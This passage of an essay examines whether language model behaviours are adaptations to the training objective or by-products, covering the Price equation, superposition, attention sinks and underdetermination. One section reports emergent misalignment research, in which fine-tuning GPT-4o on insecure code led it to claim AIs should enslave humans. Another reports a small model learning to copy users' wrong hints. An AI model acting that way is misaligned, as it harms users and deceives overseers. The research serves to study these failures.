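Novick doubts that the three kinds of adaptationism are as separate in practice as they are in logic. Biologists who recommend looking for adaptations first do so, Novick thinks, because they already consider adaptation the most important question. McCoy and colleagues similarly start with the training task because it is perhaps the most salient pressure on a model. This is sensible for someone who wants to know when a model will fail a user, but a researcher who wants to know why two models with the same objective behave differently would have less reason to start there.

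### The same argument in psychology

Thomas Griffiths, one of McCoy's co-authors, had already defended explanations of this kind in psychology. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, published by Bowers and Davis in 2012, attacked theories that explain perception, memory and reasoning as nearly optimal uses of Bayes' rule. The title refers to Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, which give fanciful accounts of how animals got their features. Bowers and Davis complain that theorists can adjust the priors, the likelihoods and the value placed on each outcome until a model fits. They argue that different data would have led to a different model but the same conclusion, that people are close to optimal.

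A calculation shows how much freedom this gives. For two possibilities, A and B, and some evidence E, Bayes' rule can be written as

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose people who have seen the evidence judge A nine times as likely as B. A theorist can explain this equally well by a prior of 3 to 1 and evidence that favours A by 3 to 1, or by a prior of 9 to 1 and evidence that favours neither. But if someone measures the prior separately and finds that it is 3 to 1, the evidence must contribute the other factor of 3. The theorist can then make the testable prediction that people with a prior of 1 to 3 who see the same evidence will judge A and B equally likely.

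Bowers and Davis also complain that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with simpler alternatives. A rule of thumb that works well will usually give answers close to the optimal ones, so we can't tell from near-optimal behaviour whether people are using Bayesian inference or a rule of thumb.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that they seldom aim to show that people are optimal. They compare behaviour with the best solution to a problem to explain why people behave as they do, which they call teleological explanation. They say experiments can refute specific models but not general frameworks. No single result could refute the germ theory of disease either, and scientists judge such frameworks by whether they keep producing successful new predictions. Griffiths and colleagues add that other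 kinds of models have just as many adjustable parts, that some Bayesian studies measured the priors first, and that researchers who start with function can go on to other questions.

In their reply, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) say they never claimed that Bayesian models are more flexible than others. They argue that a model's success doesn't support its priors if a different set would fit as well. One group had added a function to its model of motion perception to match human performance better, and still presented motion illusions as optimal. Bowers and Davis would be more impressed by a surprising prediction that other theories miss.

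The distinction between models and frameworks is sound, but it protects the framework only if people give up specific models when they fail. The language model work does fairly well by Bowers and Davis's standards. McCoy and colleagues measured the prior separately and tested predictions many people would have found surprising, but they did less to compare rival theories. GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 far better than a shift of 2, but we would expect that without Bayes' rule if networks do best at what they have practised. The stronger evidence for the Bayesian argument is that likely text helped more as the answer than as the question, which we would have less reason to expect from practice alone.

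### Looking at a model during training

Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) applies the complaint about just-so stories to research on neural networks. Researchers often study a finished network, find a pattern that makes sense, and assume the network relies on it. But the pattern may be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, or be a side effect that never did anything. Early in training, language models behave much like n-gram models, which predict the next word from only the last few. They show more grammatical patterns later. Saphra therefore recommends repeating an analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

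In an example from her own work, she and her co-authors trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. The finished classifiers fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. The team suspected that some runs were trapped in one kind of solution, but those runs might just have been slower. Checkpoints saved during training showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it over time, as expected if they were trapped. Some other models moved to the better cluster.

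Saphra's examples are mostly claims about the inside of networks, so mechanistic explanations can be just-so stories too. Her advice applies equally to explanations by objective. Anyone who looked only at the end of Singh and colleagues' training runs would have missed the in-context learning that appeared and then faded. Saphra also accepts that showing what causes a behaviour requires changing something, not just watching the model develop.

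*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tracks the overall behaviour of language models during training and finds that quite different models go through similar phases. This resembles convergent evolution, in which distantly related species come to look alike because they live in similar ways. If different architectures go through the same phases, the details of one architecture can't be the reason. The shared objective is a good candidate, but so are the regularities of language itself, and comparing models that all learn to predict text can't separate the two.

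### How far training resembles natural selection

The procedure that trains a network, gradient descent, is not literally evolution, as Saphra acknowledges. In its simplest form, each step changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Three differences from natural selection affect how much of Gould and Lewontin's critique applies.

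Engineers write down a model's training objective, whereas biologists have to work out what selection favoured. The bluebird researchers could save their theory by supposing that females were scarce. Researchers who explain a model's behaviour by next-word prediction can't suppose that the loss was something else, but they can still make suppositions about the training text, as McCoy and colleagues did to explain why GPT-4 wasn't best at the most common shift. They may be right, but Wallace defended his view of snails in the same way. Knowing the objective also doesn't settle which behaviour it favours, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same objective.

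Each step of gradient descent also adjusts all the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on the current examples, whereas evolution depends on a helpful mutation arising and surviving. Chance is therefore less likely to eliminate an improvement during training, though it still affects the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Saphra's clusters resemble the *Cerion* shells in that the same objective led to different solutions.

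By-products may be an even bigger problem for networks than for organisms. Let $b$ be any measurable behaviour, such as the probability that a model gives a certain answer to a question that never appears in training. For a small step of gradient descent, $b$ changes by about

$$\Delta b \approx -\eta \, \nabla b \cdot \nabla L.$$

Training leaves $b$ unchanged only if the direction that would change $b$ is at right angles to the direction that lowers the loss. Otherwise $b$ changes, although nothing in the objective rewards the change. A language model uses many of the same parameters for many tasks, so such side effects should be common, and researchers have measured some of them.

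The greatest advantage researchers have here over most evolutionary biologists is that they can retrain a network with one thing changed. Wei and colleagues did this with the verbs in BERT's training text, and Coda-Forno and colleagues did it with the names they hid from their masked models. Both tests could have contradicted the explanation, as the missing bluebird test could have done. Retraining could also test appeals to limited capacity, which otherwise closely resemble biologists' appeals to compromise. If a network makes an error because it is too small, a larger one trained on the same text should make it less often. But retraining a leading model is far too expensive for most researchers, and outsiders don't have the data. The best causal evidence therefore comes from small models, although many of the claims people care about concern large ones.

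These advantages don't help us decide how to divide behaviour into traits. The argument from facts that appear only once in training explains invented birthdays well but invented court cases badly, even though people call both hallucination. Looking for a single cause of hallucination may therefore repeat the mistake biologists made when they treated the chin as a single trait.

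## Traits that training produces without selecting them

Animal breeders often change traits they aren't selecting for. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter snouts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) argue in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that reinforcement learning can affect language models in the same way. They use the term trait hitchhiking for cases where a trait that the reward doesn't target becomes more or less common because of the answers it tends to occur in.

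### The Price equation

Soubki and colleagues measure hitchhiking with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The equation applies to any trait that researchers can score, such as the length or politeness of an answer.

For a single question, let $p_t(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ before a training update, and let $s_t(a)$ be the amount of the trait in that answer. The average level of the trait is $T_t = \sum_a p_t(a)\,s_t(a)$, or $E[s_t]$ for short. The update multiplies each answer's probability by some factor $\omega(a) = p_{t+1}(a)/p_t(a)$, so the new average is

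$$T_{t+1} = \sum_a p_{t+1}(a)\, s_{t+1}(a) = E[\omega\, s_{t+1}],$$

where $E$ still averages over the old probabilities. Splitting the new score into the old score plus a change, $s_{t+1} = s_t + \Delta s$, and subtracting the old average gives

$$\Delta T = E[\omega\, s_t] - E[s_t] + E[\omega\, \Delta s].$$

The new probabilities must add up to 1, so $E[\omega] = 1$. The first two terms are therefore $E[\omega\, s_t] - E[\omega]E[s_t]$, which is the covariance of $\omega$ and $s_t$, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The result is the Price equation:

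$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s_t) + E[\omega\, \Delta s].$$

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers, two of which have the trait:

| Answer | Trait | Old probability | Factor $\omega$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The average of $\omega$ times the trait is $(1.6 + 1.2)/4 = 0.7$. Subtracting $1 \times 0.5$ leaves a covariance of 0.2, so the trait rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

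Soubki and colleagues call the covariance the selection term and $E[\omega\,\Delta s]$ the transmission term. Transmission is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because a polite answer is just as polite after the update. It can be nonzero for traits inside the network, because training may change how the network represents the same text. If the internal score of answer 1 fell from 1 to 0.5 in the example, transmission would be $0.25 \times 1.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.2$ and the average would stay at 0.5.

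The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for adaptations as well as by-products. If the trait in the table were politeness, the covariance would be 0.2 whether graders rewarded politeness itself or rewarded accuracy and the polite answers happened to be more accurate. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what graders rewarded.

Soubki and colleagues first used an artificial setting with 512 made-up questions, each with 16 possible answers. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. They varied which answers had the trait but kept the rewards the same, so any change in how common it became was a by-product of training. The trait spread when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was more common among low-quality ones.

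### Learning to follow hints

Soubki and colleagues next used a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has only half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions, such as $(36 + 22) \times 6$, by choosing from four options. Each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." A right answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0, whether or not it agreed with the hint. The researchers varied how often the hints were right and ran each version three times, with 1,600 questions per run.

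To measure deference, they gave the model 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They calculated how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another wrong option. This difference is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them. The table shows the results alongside the average reward a model would earn in training by copying every hint.

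| Hints right in training | Reward for copying | Reward for random guessing | Deference to wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | almost none |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | almost none |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | almost total |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | almost total |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.25 | almost total |

A control group that trained without hints also showed almost no deference. In every condition, the change Soubki and colleagues calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the change they measured.

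Deference looks like an adaptation to the training questions, although it has been presented as a hitchhiker (a trait that training produces without selecting it) because the reward depended only on correctness. It grew in exactly those conditions where copying earned more reward than guessing. The model could write at most 16 tokens, which left it almost no room to work out a sum, so copying was probably the easiest way for such a small model to earn reward.

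Soubki and colleagues' example from nature has a similar problem. They describe the tail feathers of male long-tailed widowbirds, which are about half a metre long, as correlated with fitness but not a cause of it. Yet they also report a 1982 experiment in which Malte Andersson glued extra length onto some males' tails, and those males had more success in mating. If longer tails attract more mates, selection acts on the tails themselves.

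Following *wrong* hints is a better candidate for a by-product, because copying a wrong hint never earned reward during training. But a model that can't do the sum also can't tell wrong hints from right ones, so it can't learn to follow only the right ones. Whether the experiment produced an adaptation or a by-product therefore depends on whether we count following right hints and following wrong hints as one trait or two. Biologists had the same problem with the chin.

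Larger models can do these sums easily and would gain little from copying, so we can't infer from this experiment how much the same training would make them defer to users. The experiment does show that rewarding correct answers can make a model repeat users' mistakes if users are right often enough during training.

### Features inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during its training on mathematical word problems. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal numbers into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Five of the features were the most strongly associated with right answers, five were the most strongly associated with wrong answers, and five had almost no association with either.

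Over 20 updates, the features associated with right answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less active, while the other five mostly stayed close to their starting levels. The reward again depended only on whether the answer was right. Soubki and colleagues did not test whether the features helped the model find right answers, so some may have become more active because they were useful.

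In that experiment, they trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, which kept transmission at zero. When they let the whole network change, one feature associated with right answers became less active over the first three updates, although that association alone would have predicted a rise. Answers with more of the feature became more likely, which by itself raised its average by about 0.10. But the network also came to represent the same answers with less of the feature, which lowered the average by about 0.15.

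The equation requires the answers' probabilities both before and after an update, so it can divide up a change that has already happened but can't forecast one, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge. The calculated and measured changes in the features had a correlation of 0.98. Since the equation can't be false, this mainly confirms that the researchers sampled enough answers.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

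Researchers long debated whether another trait, polysemanticity, was an adaptation or a by-product before they had established how common it was. A neuron in a network computes one number from its inputs, and researchers have tried to understand networks by finding what makes each neuron active. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

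In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed that such mixing is useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises the idea, called superposition: a network can represent more features than it has neurons if few of the features are present at once. For example, a network can store three features in two neurons by giving them the directions

$$(1,\ 0), \quad (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad (-0.5,\ -0.87),$$

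which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the two results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network correctly reads that feature alone. If two features are present, each reads as only 0.5. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000. The network thus gets an extra feature at the cost of a rare error, and its first neuron responds to all three features.

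*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses when sharing neurons between features reduces the loss. In its simplified model, features share neurons only when a little more capacity for any one of them would lower the loss by the same amount. Features for which it would lower the loss more get a full dimension, and those for which it would lower the loss less get none. On this account, shared neurons are an adaptation, because they exist for their effect on the loss.

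Lecomte and colleagues showed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that mixing can also happen by accident, even in networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The random starting values can draw several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. If 1,000 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about 26% of the neurons would get two or more features. Even with 10,000 neurons, nearly 10% of the features would share a neuron.

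Both accounts predict mixed neurons, so finding more of them can't show which is correct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* suggests a better test, which is whether one can recover more features from a network's activity than it has dimensions. Accidental collisions don't require this, since they can happen even when a network has more dimensions than features.

### Fewer mixed neurons than researchers believed

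Several results from 2026 suggest that researchers had overestimated the mixing. Some of the apparent mixing may come from ambiguous words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may contain the same word. A neuron that responds to sentences about both rivers and money may just be responding to the word "bank".

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had co-written some of the work that spread the superposition view. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it.

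Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar change for the language model GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. With newer AI tools, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The network was the same both times, so much of the apparent disorder must have come from the tools or from the standard for calling a neuron interpretable.

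In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Counting the sides separately makes the standard easier to meet, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each side, counts as two successes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look mixed.

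*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two prompts with no obvious connection, one about password cracking and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper in the first and for the evangelist in the second. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

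The objective explains the "John" neuron quite well. Next-word prediction scores only the output, so it can favour a neuron that responds to different subjects when the next word is the same. The mixture of passwords and the Gospels is arbitrary, so a researcher who looked for its purpose would not find one.

The newer results don't rule out superposition. Shone and Dunlap's figure concerns concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time, so a neuron could still do unrelated things on different occasions. But other work also suggests that individual neurons are more useful for understanding models than researchers had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues,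 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons' activity is sparse and predictable and that short descriptions can capture it.

Supporters of superposition and of accidental collisions each used careful mathematics to show that neurons could come to mix unrelated features in the way they described. Neither result could establish how many neurons in real networks were mixed. If they had measured this first, they would have had a smaller and perhaps different trait to explain.

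### Effects of attention and tokens

For some odd traits, the main alternative to an explanation by the objective is the design of the network or its vocabulary. Many transformers give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it carries little information. Researchers call this an attention sink. In standard attention, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

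$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant $j$ is to $i$, and the sum covers every position that $i$ can use. The weights always add up to 1, so a part of the network that has nothing useful to look up still has to put its attention somewhere. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can use it.

Next-word prediction doesn't reward attention to the first token for its own sake. The attention formula makes the weights add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere, and training leads the model to put it where it does no harm. If this explanation is right, removing this constraint should weaken the attention sink even when the objective stays the same.

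Glitch tokens are tokens that a model almost never sees in training. They can arise because developers usually choose a model's vocabulary before they train it, and a string may be common in the text used for the vocabulary but rare in the training text. Some GPT-3 models, for example, could not repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token. The objective favours reading every token correctly, but the training text contained almost no examples of this one. The failure comes from that lack of training and serves no purpose.

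The vocabulary can also affect structures that do help with prediction. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped how the parts of a small transformer with 3 million parameters responded to different tokens during training. Spaces, line breaks and similar tokens gradually separated from the rest and formed a "spacing fin", which they connect with counting spaces. Their tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, often leaves spaces as separate tokens instead of joining them to words. Wang and colleagues say this partly explains why spaces matter so much to this model, so the importance of layout in text is probably not the only reason for the fin. They found similar structures in four copies of the network with different random starting values, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But all four copies used the same tokeniser, so this result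 doesn't rule out the tokeniser as a cause.

### Tests for by-products

One way to test whether a trait is an adaptation is to remove the pressure for it. A trait that exists because of what it does shouldn't develop when training no longer rewards that effect. A by-product should still develop, as long as training favours whatever it comes with. By this test, following hints was an adaptation, since it didn't develop when the hints were right only 25% of the time.

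To test whether a trait is a by-product, it is safer to repeat the training from the start without the suspected pressure than to continue training a finished model, because a trait can persist after the pressure for it has gone. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, bred small language models that reproduce by writing out the program that trains their successors. When selection acted on only part of that program, the selected part adapted and the rest drifted. Drift can take a long time to remove a trait, so if a trait survives for a while after the pressure is removed, that is only weak evidence that it is a by-product.

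Researchers can also separate a trait from whatever accompanies it by changing only the trait, as Andersson did when he lengthened the birds' tails. With a language model, they can add the trait to a finished answer and score it again. Suppose answers to mathematical problems grow longer during training. If adding a few irrelevant sentences leaves the reward unchanged, length itself is not rewarded, and it probably spread because longer answers contain more working. A program that checks only the final number would give this result. Human graders might score the padded answer higher, in which case length would be at least partly an adaptation.

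A similar test for next-word prediction is to change one part of the network and measure how the loss changes. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) score the connections in a one-layer transformer by how much they affect its output and whether that effect helps. They do this to find interference weights, connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Superposition could produce these as a by-product, because features that share dimensions also become connected to things unrelated to them. If a connection makes predictions worse, its present effect can't explain why it exists, although it may have helped earlier in training.

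Checkpoints show whether a trait changes at the same time as the ability it supposedly supports. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment with internal features, most of the change was over by the third to fifth update, but the share of right answers kept rising, from about 16% in the first three batches to 63% in the last three. The later improvement must have had some other source. But timing alone can't prove that a trait is useful, because a by-product may appear at the same time as the adaptation it accompanies.

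Finally, researchers can change the architecture while keeping the objective and training data the same. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier attempt with language models. Changing the activation function raised the share of neurons with a clear interpretation from 35% to 60% without harming performance, although it may have made other features harder to find.

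Such large differences show that the objective and the data alone don't require mixed neurons, but not that the mixing was an accident, because how well features can share neurons also depends on the architecture. Researchers could separate the two accounts by giving a network more and more neurons while keeping the number of features fixed. If mixing exists only to save space, it should disappear once every feature can have its own neuron, whereas accidental collisions should become rarer but continue well beyond that point.

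## Where the objective predicts behaviour badly

People use the training objective to predict what a model will do as well as to explain what it has done, but these predictions can fail. Sometimes many behaviours satisfy the objective equally well, so we can't tell from it which one to expect. Sometimes the trained model fails at a task that an ideal predictor would do well. And sometimes experts who agree about the objective draw opposite conclusions from it.

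### One objective, several behaviours

The loss is an average over the training examples, so a model's behaviour in situations that never occur in training doesn't affect it, and behaviour in rare situations affects it very little. If one example in 10,000 is of a certain kind, and a model's loss on that kind is 3 nats higher than it needs to be, the average loss rises by only 0.0003 nats. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss and behave quite differently in rare or unseen situations, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Marr's conditions for a cash register had the same weakness, since a register that never carries could meet all of them.

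In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of a small classifier on top of BERT. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

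The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. By this rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows how the 100 copies did on three types of sentence where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of sentence | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
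|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The objective and the data explain part of this. The shortcut works well on ordinary examples, so we would expect models to learn it, and the average copy did worse than chance on all three types. But the objective and the data can't explain why one copy got 66% of the swapped sentences right and another got none. McCoy, Min and Linzen attribute the difference to weak inductive bias, meaning that the learner had little tendency to prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Small accidents early in training therefore determined which solution each copy learned. These models were trained to classify sentences, not to predict the next word, but the argument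 about rare cases applies to any average loss.

### Equal loss, different networks

Models that predict equally well can also differ in what they can learn next. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial sentences. They generated the sentences from a known grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196. They then tested how well a simple classifier could identify hidden grammatical categories from each model's internal representations.

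| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to harm later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table, a hypothetical model that stores the right probabilities and nothing else, predicts perfectly but does worst on both later tasks. The model in the middle row had a second objective, so its result shows only that a worse network with nearly the same loss exists, and ordinary training might not produce one. But Liu and colleagues also found that, under ordinary training, larger models did better on the later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

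One explanation is that training prefers flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and its loss is $(uv-1)^2$. The loss is zero both at $u=v=1$ and at $u=4$, $v=0.25$. The total curvature at a zero-loss point is $2(u^2+v^2)$, which is 4 for the first pair and about 32 for the second, so the first solution is flatter.

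Text is partly unpredictable even for a perfect model, so individual examples keep pushing the parameters around after the average loss has reached its minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, this jostling moves the parameters along the set of best solutions according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4}\,\nabla_\Gamma \, \mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\right],$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the curvature in all directions and $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the slope measured only along that set. In their experiments, curvature fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models grew, while accuracy on a later task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. The proof covers the simplest form of gradient descent, whereas the experiments used a more elaborate one, and size may help for other reasons. Still, flatness is a good example of a preference that comes from the training procedure and appears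 nowhere in the objective.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

Underdetermination can have more serious effects than mistakes about grammar. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for new requests more than 80% of the time, as one would expect from the objective. But on selected questions unrelated to code, it also gave malicious answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, it asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi ideology. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

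The fine-tuning objective was to make insecure code more likely in reply to coding requests. A model could meet this objective by writing worse code and changing in no other way, or by becoming malicious in general. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example for teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the broad misalignment in the first models. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters, since someone who slips flaws into code unasked probably means harm.

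Several groups have investigated why training favours the broad solution. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared the internal features of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o produce malicious responses, and weakening it suppressed such responses in the fine-tuned models.

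The feature came from a sparse autoencoder trained on pretraining text, which suggests that GPT-4o could already represent malicious characters. Making such a character more prominent may be the easiest way to make many kinds of bad answer more likely. Experiments with reinforcement learning support this idea. Rewarding o3-mini for bad advice also made it broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer.

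Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for the narrow solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the step size changed during training. No run combined an equal or lower loss with clearly better behaviour on other subjects. A narrow solution may still exist, because these runs may all have ended up in the same region. Zhang and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found the broad solution easier to reach than the narrow one.

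They also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a public forum, using the most popular answers in one set and the least popular in another. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the unpopular answers caused more. This complicates the explanation based on malicious characters, because good chemistry answers are hardly evidence of bad intent. Some of the misalignment may come from fine-tuning that overwrites a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had never had safety training.

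*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil persona. The model's answers tended to be less malicious the further a test question was from the fine-tuning questions, as measured in the original model's internal representation. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For models without the fine-tuning, it was close to zero. Writing the same harmful content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

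The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts behaviour. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the network layer that worked best, although many other layers gave similar results. For three of the four datasets, questions near the training data were also more open-ended, which may give a model more room to say something malicious. But the researchers could calculate the distances before any fine-tuning, so their method is closer to a forecast than most explanations of emergent misalignment.

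*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that superficial features of the data can mislead researchers. It reports that a few harmless examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this effect depended largely on a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

Someone who knew only the fine-tuning objective would not have expected the model to give malicious answers about politics or marriage. Predicting those answers would also have required knowing the model's inductive bias from pretraining and small details of the fine-tuning examples, such as their format and length.

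### A puzzle that practice doesn't solve

In the cases so far, the objective did not determine the behaviour. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task where it does, because an ideal predictor would solve every puzzle. Yet a model can train on hundreds of thousands of these puzzles and still do no better than chance.

In one task, several paths lead out from a central point, like the spokes of a wheel. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. For example, if the connections are 7→4, 2→9, 5→7 and 5→2, the start is 5 and the goal is 9, then the answer is 5, 2, 9. The easy method is to work backwards from the goal, because only 2 leads to 9 and only 5 leads to 2.

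In training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each word of the answer after seeing the correct words before it, even if it would have written different ones. When the model has to predict the 9, it has already seen the 2, so it only has to look up the connection that starts with 2. This shortcut works for every point on the path except the one after the start, where the model must choose between 7 and 2. To choose correctly, it needs to have planned the route, but the shortcut has given it no practice at planning.

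Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 puzzles and tested them on new ones of exactly the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large with paths of five points, counting the start:

| Number of paths | Ordinary training | Answer written from goal to start | Earlier answer words hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
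| 20 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

With ordinary training, GPT-2 did about as well as someone who picks a path at random. It solved nearly every puzzle when it wrote the answer backwards, which removes the need to plan. Hiding the earlier answer words, which removes the shortcut, also worked unless the puzzle became too hard to learn at all.

To confirm that the models used the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step. The models almost always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the puzzles with 20 paths.

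A model can't learn the first step by itself, even when that is the only step it still gets wrong, because finding it requires a chain of lookups. One wrong link makes the answer useless, so training has no partial success to build on. With 10 possible operations for each link, a chain of five would have 100,000 combinations and a chain of 20 would have $10^{20}$. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 to predict only the first step, and it again did no better than chance. The model could have learned the links one at a time from the later steps, but the shortcut let it predict those steps without learning the links.

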